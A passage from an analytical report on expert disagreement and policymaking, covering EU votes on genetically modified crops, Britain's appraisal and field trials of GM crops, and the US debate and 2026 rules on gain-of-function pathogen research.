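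Some farmers still wanted to grow MON 810 against their government's wishes. Giorgio Fidenato planted it in north-eastern Italy in 2014, in breach of an Italian ban, and the authorities prosecuted him. The Italian courts asked the EU's highest court whether the precautionary principle could justify an emergency ban on a crop the Union had already approved. In 2017 the court ruled that Italy could not ban the maize without a scientific reason, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *Italy’s GMO corn ban unlawful, European Union court rules* (2017) reports.

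Italy had by then opted out under the new directive, and Fidenato's challenge to that ban failed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) upheld the opt-out procedure in February, including the rule that a country need not justify a ban to which the company has tacitly agreed. It said lawmakers have broad discretion in a field with such political, economic and social consequences. Geraci, in *The Regionalisation of the EU Single Food Market*, sees the judgment as a move away from a "science-centric" model. The judgment leaves an awkward gap, since the seed company's silence counts as consent and the farmer who wants the seed has no say.

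The opt-out suits cultivation because each field lies within one country. Food and feed cross borders, so a country that banned modified soya would have to stop it arriving from the rest of the single market, where there are no internal customs checks. The Commission proposed a similar opt-out for food and feed in April 2015, but the European Parliament rejected it by a large majority, so the soybean was still going through the old procedure in 2026.

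### Was the disagreement about science?

Scientists have disagreed about modified crops. The dispute over Mexican maize divided geneticists from ecologists, and more than 300 researchers signed the statement denying that there is a consensus on safety. If such doubts drove the votes, we would expect governments to worry more about growing a crop than about importing its grain, because only a growing crop can affect local insects or spread its genes to neighbouring fields. The votes on 1507 maize fit this well, since governments supported it by 17 to 9 as food and feed in 2011 but opposed it by 19 to 5 for cultivation in 2014. But the difference could also come from a wish to protect small farms or a country's reputation for natural food, so it doesn't show which concern mattered more.

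Other votes are harder to explain by scientific doubt. In 2010 four types of maize received the same tally of 13 countries in favour, 11 against and 3 abstaining. These products had traits in common, and a government that distrusted EFSA's methods might reasonably have opposed them all. But the Commission also reports that votes on two modified carnations ended in no opinion. Governments are unlikely to have had serious scientific doubts about the carnations, which were approved only as ornamental flowers.

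In 2005 ministers rejected all eight Commission proposals to lift national bans on modified crops, as a Commission statement in Times Higher Education's *GMOs* records. It was their first qualified majority against the Commission on this subject. At the same meeting they failed to agree on whether to allow imports of another maize. Ministers broadly agreed that a country should be able to refuse a modified crop, even though they were divided over the maize itself.

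The Commission concluded that countries' objections were "most often not based on scientific considerations". It was not neutral, because it was being blamed for the approvals and wanted to change the rules. But its explanation is plausible, because until 2015 a country that wanted to ban an approved crop had to offer scientific evidence of risk, and WTO rules also favoured bans based on such evidence. A minister whose voters disliked industrial farming, or distrusted the companies selling the seed, had to cite risks such as harm to insects or allergic reactions if she wanted a ban that might survive in court. Seventeen countries opted out once they no longer had to give a reason.

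Governments' own views of the science may also have influenced their votes. A 2010 survey found that Europeans tended to regard modified food as unsafe, and their governments may have been sincerely reflecting that fear. But a favourable opinion from EFSA did not remove the fear, and some people said they would refuse modified food even if it were safe. For food and feed, scientific disagreement therefore seems to have shaped how governments argued more than it caused the deadlock. For cultivation, it may have been part of the cause, but it was probably not enough to produce the deadlock alone.

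### New genomic techniques

Since the Union wrote its original rules, breeders have learned to make small, targeted changes to a plant's own genes, or to insert genes from plants it could breed with. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the existing law on modified organisms covered plants made with the newer targeted methods. The Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and Parliament adopted the final text on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026).

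The new regulation divides these plants into two classes, NGT-1 and NGT-2, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law will treat them much like ordinary plants, although their seed will carry a label and organic farmers may not use them. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot qualify as NGT-1. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes. They will still need a risk assessment and approval, and countries will be able to ban their cultivation, as they can now.

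The governments therefore reached a qualified majority on a law covering a whole range of plants, although they had not reached one on a single soybean. Some had changed their position. Nikolas Farantouris, a Greek opposition member of the European Parliament, complained in LiFO's *Μεταλλαγμένα* that his government had broken with Greece's long-standing opposition to modified plants. Politicians writing a law could also bargain over things that EFSA does not assess, which probably helped. Supporters talked about competitiveness and adapting to climate change, while the organic movement objected to patents, missing food labels and corporate control of seeds. The Parliament got herbicide-tolerant plants excluded, and organic farmers got labelled seed but not the ban on patents they wanted.

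The rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. The Commission still has to specify how a company proves that its plant belongs in NGT-1. Until the rules apply, even a plant with one small change to its own genes needs approval under the old law, which includes a vote by the member states.

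## Genetically modified crops in Britain: setting the disagreements side by side

Governments in the European Union voted on one modified crop at a time and nearly always failed to reach a majority. Between 1998 and 2004, Britain tried other ways of handling the same dispute. Two researchers mapped how specialists' preferences depended on their assumptions. The British government paid for large field trials, a science review and a public debate, and then decided on each crop separately.

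### Mapping twelve opinions

Andy Stirling studied science policy at the University of Sussex, and Sue Mayer directed GeneWatch UK, a campaign group worried about genetic modification. In the late 1990s they interviewed specialists about modified oilseed rape. Stirling and Mayer (2001) complained in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* that regulators' existing procedures neglected many of a crop's possible effects.

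The researchers used multi-criteria mapping, an interview method in which each participant scores the same options on their own criteria. The researchers then compare the rankings instead of merging them. According to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, the twelve participants came from companies producing modified crops, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, university institutes and environmental organisations. Unilever, the food company, paid for the study, and a panel of groups with widely differing views oversaw it.

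The interview has four steps. The lengths below come from the current manual, by Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*.

1. Identify the options (10 to 20 minutes). All twelve specialists considered organic farming, integrated pest management, conventional intensive farming, and modified rape under three different sets of rules. They could add options of their own, and between them they added 18.
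2. Define the criteria (10 to 20 minutes). The twelve produced 117.
3. Score each option on each criterion (60 to 90 minutes). Participants gave one score on pessimistic assumptions and another on optimistic ones, and explained both.
4. Weight the criteria by importance (10 to 20 minutes). The software then calculated a ranking, which participants could revise if it misrepresented their view.

The following calculation is simplified and uses invented numbers. One specialist scores three options out of 100 on each of three criteria. She gives wildlife 50% of the weight, farm income 30% and consumer choice 20%. The pessimistic score comes first in each cell.

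| Option | Wildlife | Farm income | Consumer choice | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 60–90 | 20–60 | 70–90 | 50–81 |
| Conventional | 20–40 | 50–70 | 50–60 | 35–53 |
| Modified rape | 10–70 | 50–90 | 20–50 | 24–72 |

The pessimistic total for organic farming, for example, is

0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 50.

Organic farming comes first on both sets of assumptions, but modified rape at its best (72) scores higher than organic farming at its worst (50). If the specialist instead gave farm income 60% of the weight and the other criteria 20% each, the totals would be 38 to 72 for organic, 44 to 62 for conventional and 36 to 78 for modified rape. Conventional farming would then have the highest worst-case total and modified rape the highest best-case total, so her choice would depend on how cautious she was.

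A regulator could also change the result by leaving out a criterion, such as consumer choice, that she considers outside her remit. If she dropped consumer choice and kept the other two criteria weighted in their original proportion, organic farming's lead under optimistic assumptions would shrink from 9 points to about 1.

### Why the specialists ranked the options differently

Organic farming tended to do best overall, though not for every participant. On environmental criteria, participants with different outlooks placed it clearly above the genetically modified options. They disagreed about how to regulate genetically modified oilseed rape, and only the government's advisers preferred voluntary controls, which were government policy at the time, to legal ones.

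Stirling and Mayer found that the specialists differed most over which issues to include, how to define them and how to measure an option's performance. Technical uncertainties and the weight given to wildlife and profit also mattered, but less. Every participant, including those from government and industry, had at least one criterion that the official approval process did not cover. More research on the official questions would therefore have left much of the disagreement unresolved.

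The mapping also showed some agreement that had not been apparent in the public argument. One industry participant scored organic farming as high as any modified option. An opponent of modified crops conceded that some of them, at their best, might match some of the alternatives at their worst. People on all sides valued a mixture of farming methods, because nobody could be sure which would turn out badly.

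The views of twelve hand-picked specialists cannot show what most experts think, let alone the public, and a different twelve might not have ranked organic farming first. The scoring method also lets a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another. Someone who thinks moving genes between species is wrong whatever the benefits can only rule the option out. The participants were mostly interviewed alone, so they had little chance to change each other's minds.

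Later projects dealt with some of this. In London, researchers had four twelve-person panels of residents map ways to relieve the shortage of kidneys for transplant while specialists did the same. The University of Sussex reports that some policies came out clearly ahead despite wide disagreement. So mapping disagreements can also reveal an option that most people would accept, which is what robust decision making is meant to find.

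### The science review and "GM Nation?"

The government's science review, led by its chief scientific adviser, David King, brought together supporters and critics of modified crops. The panel reported in July 2003 that the crops then on sale posed a very low risk to human health, but that their effects on farmland wildlife were less certain. It recommended judging each crop separately. Stirling, who sat on the panel, recalls that the report described gaps in knowledge and differing views, and was "neither a red nor a green light" for the technology. He thinks this openness helped supporters and critics work together, because neither side had to lose.

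The public debate, "GM Nation?", took place that summer. People held more than 600 meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. Most respondents were hostile to modified crops, and more than half never wanted them grown in Britain. The organisers had foreseen that people who chose to take part were unlikely to be typical, so they also recruited 77 members of the public to discussion groups that met twice. These recruits were less hostile at first and saw more possible benefits, but their doubts about the risks grew as they learned more.

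Many of the objections had little to do with laboratory safety. According to *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer*, the debate revealed serious concern that risk assessments were too narrow and that nobody had properly examined what the crops were for. Interviews with specialists had shown something similar a few years earlier. The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had spent months questioning scientists and then had to recommend rules, whereas "GM Nation?" collected opinions without asking anyone to reach a decision, and it finished before the field trial results came out.

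### The Farm Scale Evaluations

The field trials, called the Farm Scale Evaluations, addressed the much narrower question of whether clearing weeds more thoroughly would leave less food for insects and birds. Companies had modified beet, maize and oilseed rape to survive weedkillers that destroy almost every other plant, so farmers growing these crops could kill more of the weeds in their fields. In 1999 the industry agreed not to grow the crops commercially until the trials were over.

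From 2000 to 2002, farmers sowed roughly 60 to 70 fields of each crop, half of each field with the modified variety and half with a conventional one. They treated each half with the weedkillers suited to its variety. Ecologists counted weeds, seeds and insects on both sides. Because the two halves had the same soil, weather and farmer, differences between them probably came from the crop and its weedkiller.

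| Crop | Wildlife on the modified half | Government decision, March 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Beet | Worse than on the conventional half | No cultivation as practised in the trials |
| Spring oilseed rape | Worse than on the conventional half | No cultivation as practised in the trials |
| Maize | Better than on the conventional half | Approval in principle, with conditions |

Maize differed largely because many farmers sprayed the conventional half with atrazine, a weedkiller so effective that the modified half had more weeds. The European Union was about to withdraw atrazine, which made the comparison look out of date. The trial scientists later calculated that the withdrawal would reduce the advantage of modified maize but not eliminate it. Results for a fourth crop, winter oilseed rape, followed in 2005 and again showed fewer bees and butterflies on the modified half.

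Some scientists objected that the ecologists had measured the effects of a weedkiller rather than of genetic modification. Breeders can also produce weedkiller-tolerant plants by conventional means, and these scientists thought the fair comparison was with such a plant. Stirling and Mayer reply that the modification changes how farmers manage the field, so it is reasonable to study its effect on wildlife. Both points seem right. The trials were good evidence about these crops grown in this way, but a poor guide to modified crops with other traits.

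### A decision for each crop, and no crops

In March 2004 Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, made decisions that closely followed the trial results. She opposed growing the beet and the rape as farmers had grown them in the trials. She accepted the maize in principle, provided that farmers managed it as in the trials or in some other way that did no more harm, and that the company studied what would happen once atrazine was no longer in use.

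Bayer, which owned the maize, gave it up about three weeks later, saying the conditions had made it uneconomic. British farmers therefore grew none of the three crops commercially.

The trials had worked as a way of reaching a decision. Ministers could give different answers for different crops because the ecologists had measured something both sides could check, and because a bad result for beet did not depend on anyone's opinion of genetic engineering. But the government had set aside much of what people had said in "GM Nation?", where many had rejected the maize too. It is hard to call the outcome a success for the crops' supporters or for a government that had wanted to keep the option open. Tait (2018) notes in *Risk Governance of Genetically Modified Crops in Europe* that there is still very little agreement about what went wrong in governing these crops, or where and why.

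### The case for plural advice

In *Nature* in 2010, Stirling drew a general lesson from these experiences. Governments usually want a single scientific answer, and committees usually try to supply one. He argued that where knowledge is uncertain, experts should instead give "plural and conditional" advice, setting out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence and the assumptions, values or interests each depends on. Politicians would then choose among the interpretations and be accountable for their choice.

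His best evidence comes from energy. He compared 63 studies that put a price on the damage that different ways of generating power do to health and the environment. Many reported little or no uncertainty, and a minister who read only one would not know how much the results varied. Across the studies, estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, and their ranges overlapped so much that they could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

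Stirling also points to the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates, whose members make their differing recommendations and reasons public. The committee still reaches a decision every time, which suggests that open disagreement need not cause paralysis. It can do so because its members vote and the majority binds the rest, whereas most scientific panels only advise.

Several British civil servants told Stirling that crop mapping results in this form would be "absolutely no use" for making policy. But when he finally presented the results to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, he found her very positive about seeing the alternatives laid out. He concluded that the resistance came from the people around the minister. The evidence is one meeting, described by the researcher whose work she praised, but it counts against the assumption that politicians always want a single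 answer.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, when British ministers kept saying that they were "following the science", the political scientists Moore and MacKenzie (2020) made a related argument in *Policymaking During Crises*. They argue that once experts' disagreements, and the reasons for them, are public, leaders find it harder to hide behind experts and easier to change course. A minister who has already acknowledged the case against a policy can abandon it later without seeming to have caved in to pressure.

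They suggest several ways to organise this. Committees could publish carefully written minority reports, or vote, as American expert committees have done on whether a substance causes cancer. Those votes showed that specialists from different disciplines judged the risk differently. Governments could also set up a permanent body of experts from many fields, so that a leader could not choose the advisers after a crisis had begun.

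### Separate panels or one mixed panel?

People who favour plural advice disagree about whether experts should argue with each other before they report. The philosopher Stephen John would keep them apart. His example is the British committee that advised against vaccinating adolescents for COVID-19 in 2021. It had considered the direct medical benefits to adolescents but not the indirect ones, such as less time in isolation and less spread of the disease. Ministers did not follow the advice, and John thinks they were justified. He would have several panels each make a recommendation from its own mixture of science and values, and let politicians decide which perspective matters most.

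Bschir and Lohse (2025), in *On Elephants and Octopuses*, a reply in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, would put the different specialists on one panel. John compares his separate panels to the blind men in the fable who each feel a different part of an elephant. Bschir and Lohse answer that a problem such as a pandemic is more like an octopus, which changes shape. Unless the specialists talk to each other, they may not be analysing the same problem. Arguing can also expose assumptions that they have stopped noticing in their own disciplines. The panel would still not have to agree, because it would give ministers a few policy options, such as one that prioritises individual health and one that prioritises limiting the social harm of a lockdown.

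John has two worries about such mixing. Disciplines use different methods and standards of evidence, so combining them is slow and expensive. Values are also so closely tied to those methods that experts who adjust their values to suit a panel may lose some of the competence that made them worth consulting. Bschir and Lohse concede that combining disciplines is expensive, but think experts can learn the limits of their own approach without lowering its standards.

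On this point they seem to have the better case for most technologies. The geneticists and ecologists in the maize dispute would have gained from questioning each other before a minister had to choose between them. But a mixed panel can also drop an option before any politician sees it, so the choice of members matters even more than for separate panels.

### Would politicians just pick the expert they like?

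An obvious objection to plural advice is that it lets a minister decide first and then quote whichever expert agrees with her. Stirling's energy studies support this objection as much as they support him, because a range wide enough to justify any decision can also justify one she has already made.

Bschir and Lohse take the danger seriously and claim that a mixed panel reduces it, because the panel's members weigh and filter the evidence before ministers see the options. This is plausible, but it is based on how such panels should work, not on measurements of how ministers behave.

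Single-voice advice does not prevent selection either. Moore and MacKenzie point out that leaders are usually free to listen to whichever experts they wish, so they can choose a congenial committee and defer to its one conclusion. They can also ignore the committee, as British ministers did over vaccinating adolescents. Stirling thinks single conclusions are the easiest kind of advice to manipulate. He cites the 2003 science review as an example of pressure becoming visible, because its minutes recorded covert attempts to damage the career of a panel member, Stirling himself. Plural advice did not stop the pressure, although the public record made it harder to deny.

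When ministers decided on modified crops in 2004, they had a review, a debate and a set of trials, and they relied mostly on the trials. They may have picked the evidence that suited them, though a government looking for an excuse to approve the crops would have been unlikely to choose trials that went against two of the three crops tested.

There is better evidence on another worry, that people will stop trusting experts who admit doubt. Moore and MacKenzie cite an experiment in which people saw numerical estimates of the uncertainty about subjects such as climate change and immigration. Participants became more aware of the uncertainty, but their trust did not fall appreciably. This result may not apply to open disputes, because reading that a figure could be somewhat higher or lower is much milder than watching two professors contradict each other.

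A minister can probably pick and choose among experts more easily when they have to disclose less. If each expert supplies only a conclusion, she can quote the one she prefers. The mapping study also included the experts' scores, so a British minister who chose its industry specialist would have had to explain why that specialist scored organic farming level with the best of the modified crops.

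## Gain-of-function research, 2011–2026: a risk analysis that did not settle the dispute

Before British ministers decided on genetically modified crops, ecologists counted the weeds and insects in trial fields. Nobody can run a similar trial to find out how often a laboratory virus would start a pandemic, because the trial itself could start one. The American government instead tried to estimate the risk through analysis, which left the experts about as divided as before. In 2026 the government prohibited federal funding for the experiments it considered most dangerous.

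In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an infectious agent or toxin so that it causes more disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. The scientists hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP's infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. Critics fear that an altered virus will escape and start the kind of outbreak the research is meant to help prevent.

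### Two influenza papers

In 2011 two laboratories reported H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent his to *Nature*. The editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at that stage over the risk of misuse.

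In December the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. By the end of March 2012 it had seen revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that year.

The viruses already existed when the question reached the board, so the board could influence only who read about them. It had approved a proposal for overseeing such research in June 2007, but *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* notes that no policy followed until the two papers prompted one almost five years later. No experiments were on hold in those years, so scientists who wanted to do this research had no reason to press for a decision.

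In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in their work, which they later extended to a year. They still defended the work as safe and important. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that three leading researchers then called for it to resume, because the conditions "have been met in some countries" and nearly met in others. Unlike the Asilomar scientists, who had agreed on safeguards before they went back to work, the influenza researchers ended their pause on their own judgement while governments were still writing rules.

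### Two estimates of the same risk

The argument resumed in July 2014, when two groups issued rival statements. The Cambridge Working Group, whose founders included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, wanted scientists to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until the risks and benefits had been assessed objectively. Scientists for Science replied that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely and had to do so to understand disease. Both statements drew many signatures. The groups disagreed as much about whether the work should continue during an assessment as about how dangerous it was.

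Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, published a numerical estimate that year in the journal *mBio*. They multiplied three factors:

1. *The chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected.* American laboratories at the second-highest safety level had recorded four infections with dangerous agents in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year.
2. *The chance that the infection spreads out of control.* They took a range of 5% to 60% from computer simulations.
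3. *The number of deaths in a pandemic.* They put this between 2 million and 1.4 billion.

The first two factors imply that each laboratory has a 0.01% to about 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. At 0.1%, one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that it does the work.

Fouchier answered in the same journal in 2015. He calculated that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years.

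The table compares the highest probability in the first estimate with Fouchier's. It uses the same chance of spread and the same worst-case death toll for both to isolate the difference, so his infection figure can be calculated by division.

| Factor | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection in a laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | About 1 in 20 billion |
| Chance that it spreads | 60% | 60% |
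| Chance of a pandemic in a laboratory-year | About 1 in 830 | 1 in 33 billion |
| Deaths in the worst pandemic | 1.4 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Expected deaths in a laboratory-year | About 1.7 million | 0.04 |

The two infection figures differ by a factor of 40 million, while the range for spread, 5% to 60%, covers only a factor of 12. Experts could have agreed completely on how influenza spreads through a city and still disagreed about the research.

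Fouchier thought the American records were a poor guide to the risk in his own laboratory. None of the recorded infections involved a virus. His staff were vaccinated, worked behind additional physical barriers and had antiviral drugs available, and he lowered his estimate of the risk to allow for such precautions.

These reductions multiply only if the precautions fail independently. If they do, eight precautions that each stop nine infections out of ten would cut the risk by a factor of 100 million. But if a single mistake defeats all of them in one case out of a thousand, as when somebody carries a mislabelled sample to an ordinary bench, they cut the risk by a factor of only about 1,000, however many there are. The chance of a pandemic would then be roughly one in a million a year, about 40,000 times Fouchier's figure and a thousandth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate.

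The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but mistakes of this sort do happen. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis written for the NIH, mentions mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 that occurred in American government laboratories shortly before October 2014. These mishaps make a figure of one in 33 billion years very hard to believe, but they don't show that Fouchier's laboratory was as risky as the average one, and he had a fair point about the records.

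The two estimates also apply to somewhat different questions. A Dutch inspector might want to know the risk from one well-run laboratory, whereas a government funding a field has to consider every laboratory likely to join it. If each laboratory had a 0.2% annual risk of infection, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one infection and a 1% to 11% chance of starting a pandemic.

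### The assessment the government ordered

In October 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for experiments that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had federal money to stop such experiments. The biosecurity board would recommend what to do next, and the NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits.

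Gryphon's report of about a thousand pages came out in 2016. Gryphon concluded that too little was known about how often laboratory workers make mistakes to predict how often accidents would infect them. It therefore compared the risks of altered and unaltered viruses instead of estimating the absolute risk of either. That was probably the honest choice, but it left out the absolute risk, on which Fouchier and his critics differed by a factor of millions. Sarewitz's argument that research can feed a controversy only partly fits this case, because the central question was factual and there was too little data to answer it.

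Gryphon described the benefits mostly in words rather than numbers, so they were hard to compare with the risks. A laboratory would be worth funding if it saved about one life every 20 years by Fouchier's figures, but it might have to save thousands or even a million lives every year by Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Few people could say which of these thresholds a study of viral evolution would meet.

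Experts also disagreed about what to compare the research with. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, applied the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics. They read it as allowing scientists to risk human life only if the benefits outweigh the risk and could not be obtained by a safer method. An experiment that yields a useful vaccine would still fail this test if researchers could have developed the vaccine in a safer way.

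Scientists are still arguing about gain-of-function research. In August 2026 W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff wrote in the *Baltimore Sun* that knowing which genetic changes make microbes more or less virulent is essential for detecting, preventing and treating pandemic disease. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson objected in *Headwinds and harm* that they had lumped dangerous experiments together with harmless ones, and asked for one example of a dangerous experiment that had helped produce a test, drug or vaccine. This is a good question, though the benefits of basic research can take decades to appear and may be hard to trace to a single experiment.

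People also meant different things by "gain of function". *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes speakers at a January 2016 meeting imploring the board to be precise and to give examples of experiments that should or should not go ahead. Two people can agree on the risk of every experiment and still disagree about the risk of "gain-of-function research" if they include different experiments in it.

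Critics also had reason to doubt the independence of the process, because the NIH funded the research, commissioned the assessment and housed the advisory board. The board was fairly broad, with 25 voting members from fields that included public health, national security and law enforcement as well as microbiology. But that breadth was unlikely to persuade anyone who thought the NIH should not judge its own grants.

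The government announced the pause without saying what level of risk would be low enough to end it, so no result from the risk analysis could have shown either side that it had lost.

### Case-by-case review, 2017–2025

The board recommended resuming funding once closer review was in place for a small class of experiments. The health department agreed and lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the new framework covered pathogens that scientists had enhanced and that were "likely" to spread uncontrollably among people and "likely" to cause serious illness or death. It excluded pathogens found in nature, however dangerous.

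Officials made this decision without scientific consensus. They no longer needed a risk estimate for the whole field, because they could consider one proposal at a time. The disagreement moved into the reviews, where outsiders could see little of it. Klotz and Koblentz, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish each review before the experiment began and to have a senior official sign every approval.

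COVID-19 made the dispute much more political. Some people suspected that the pandemic had begun in a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to infected animals. Partly because of concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, the White House issued rules in May 2024 that would send more studies to special review (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in a *New York Times* interview (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not learn the details of risky projects.

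The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, but they took almost fifteen months.

Projects stayed suspended in the meantime. Huxiu, a Chinese site that carried a translation of *Science*'s reporting, puts the number at 40 and says about half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Some of the others studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. Government delay had allowed every experiment to continue between 2007 and 2012, but in 2025 it stopped even some that few experts would have called a pandemic risk.

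### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July and came out on 28 July. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
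- weakening immunity or a vaccine's protection against it;
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Earlier rules relied heavily on lists of pathogens. The new policy can apply to any agent but exempts purely computational work unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" is involved.

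A second category, "potential" dangerous research, covers experiments that could lead to one of these outcomes. The government may fund them only after an independent third-party review body has examined them. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The lead researcher declares in writing whether the project falls into either category. If it may, she and a review committee at her institution write a first analysis of its risks and benefits.
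2. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the prohibited category.
3. The review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. It can take 30 days or less in an emergency or for national security.
4. The funding agency decides.

The body must publish its members' names and an annual report, and its members cannot have conflicts of interest. It can audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. But the funding agencies set it up, and government officials can sit on it, so it is more independent of individual grants than of the government.

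A researcher whose work may have crossed into the prohibited category must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that violate the rules can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. According to a lawyers' summary on Mondaq, a false declaration could also lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who defraud the government.

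### Too loose and too strict

The new U.S. rules on risky pathogen research could prove too loose or too strict, depending on how officials interpret them. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, had long campaigned for tighter controls, but he told Reardon for *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy's purpose was to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease.

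The policy's text supports Lipsitch's complaint. An experiment with a "substantial" risk of a listed outcome can't receive federal money, while one that experts expect to produce such an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood" needs only a review. The policy doesn't define "substantial", so a biologist who expects a 10% chance of making a virus more transmissible can't tell which rule applies. If Fouchier and Lipsitch were both on the review body, they might agree on the wording and still classify the same experiment differently.

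The policy is also unclear about how much benefits count. Its main table prohibits dangerous research, but a footnote says officials should weigh a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures against its harms. Depending on how strict they are, agencies could ignore the footnote or use it to approve much of this research.

Researchers are the first to judge their own projects, which may let some dangerous work through, but the heavy penalties encourage them to avoid anything doubtful. Gronvall adds, in Huxiu's translation, that scientists often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. The American Society for Microbiology expects the broad categories to weaken the country's response to outbreaks, and its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

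The government presents breadth as an advantage. HHS, the health department, says the policy is based on what research could lead to rather than on a limited list of pathogens. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the department's preparedness office, describes the policy as one clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, has argued that funding agencies will no longer assess their own work. The review body does address one of the main complaints about the earlier system. The claim that the standard is clear is much weaker, because the threshold is undefined.

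Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, supports the policy. He points out that most of the seven categories go back to a 2004 expert report, so biologists have had time to get used to them. He also thinks no list could anticipate every experiment, so he sees case-by-case review of the grey areas as a strength.

He quotes an article in which Bhattacharya compares the policy to Enrico Fermi's first nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. By this account, Fermi went ahead only after calculating that there was no chance of blowing up the city. The comparison fits badly because Fermi could base his calculation on measurements of the materials in his reactor, while biologists who tried a similar calculation in 2014 and 2015 got answers that differed by a factor of millions. A review body would face the same lack of data on human error.

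### Waiting for guidance

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to explain how they would apply it. Counted from the date on the document, the deadline was 17 November 2026. (An earlier passage gives them 180 days, which would mean January 2027.) On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* was still advising researchers to watch for the guidance. The review body was due in October, but it does not seem to have been announced either.

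The suspended projects can't restart until both exist. The people who have to write the guidance therefore lose little by being late, while the researchers lose time and perhaps staff. The NIH was also slow to loosen its recombinant DNA rules after 1976, but those rules had let most experiments continue. (In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing those guidelines too, with a broader biosafety policy.)

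### Mirror organisms

A footnote adds a technology that does not yet exist, the mirror organism. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but organisms use only one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror organism would be a microbe made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise or digest it, so in theory it could spread largely unchecked.

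In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create such an organism without strong evidence that it would be safe. Some of them had previously hoped to make one. They expected that making one would take at least a decade, which they saw as a chance to act before anyone succeeded. Wain-Hobson welcomes the funding ban as what many of them had in mind.

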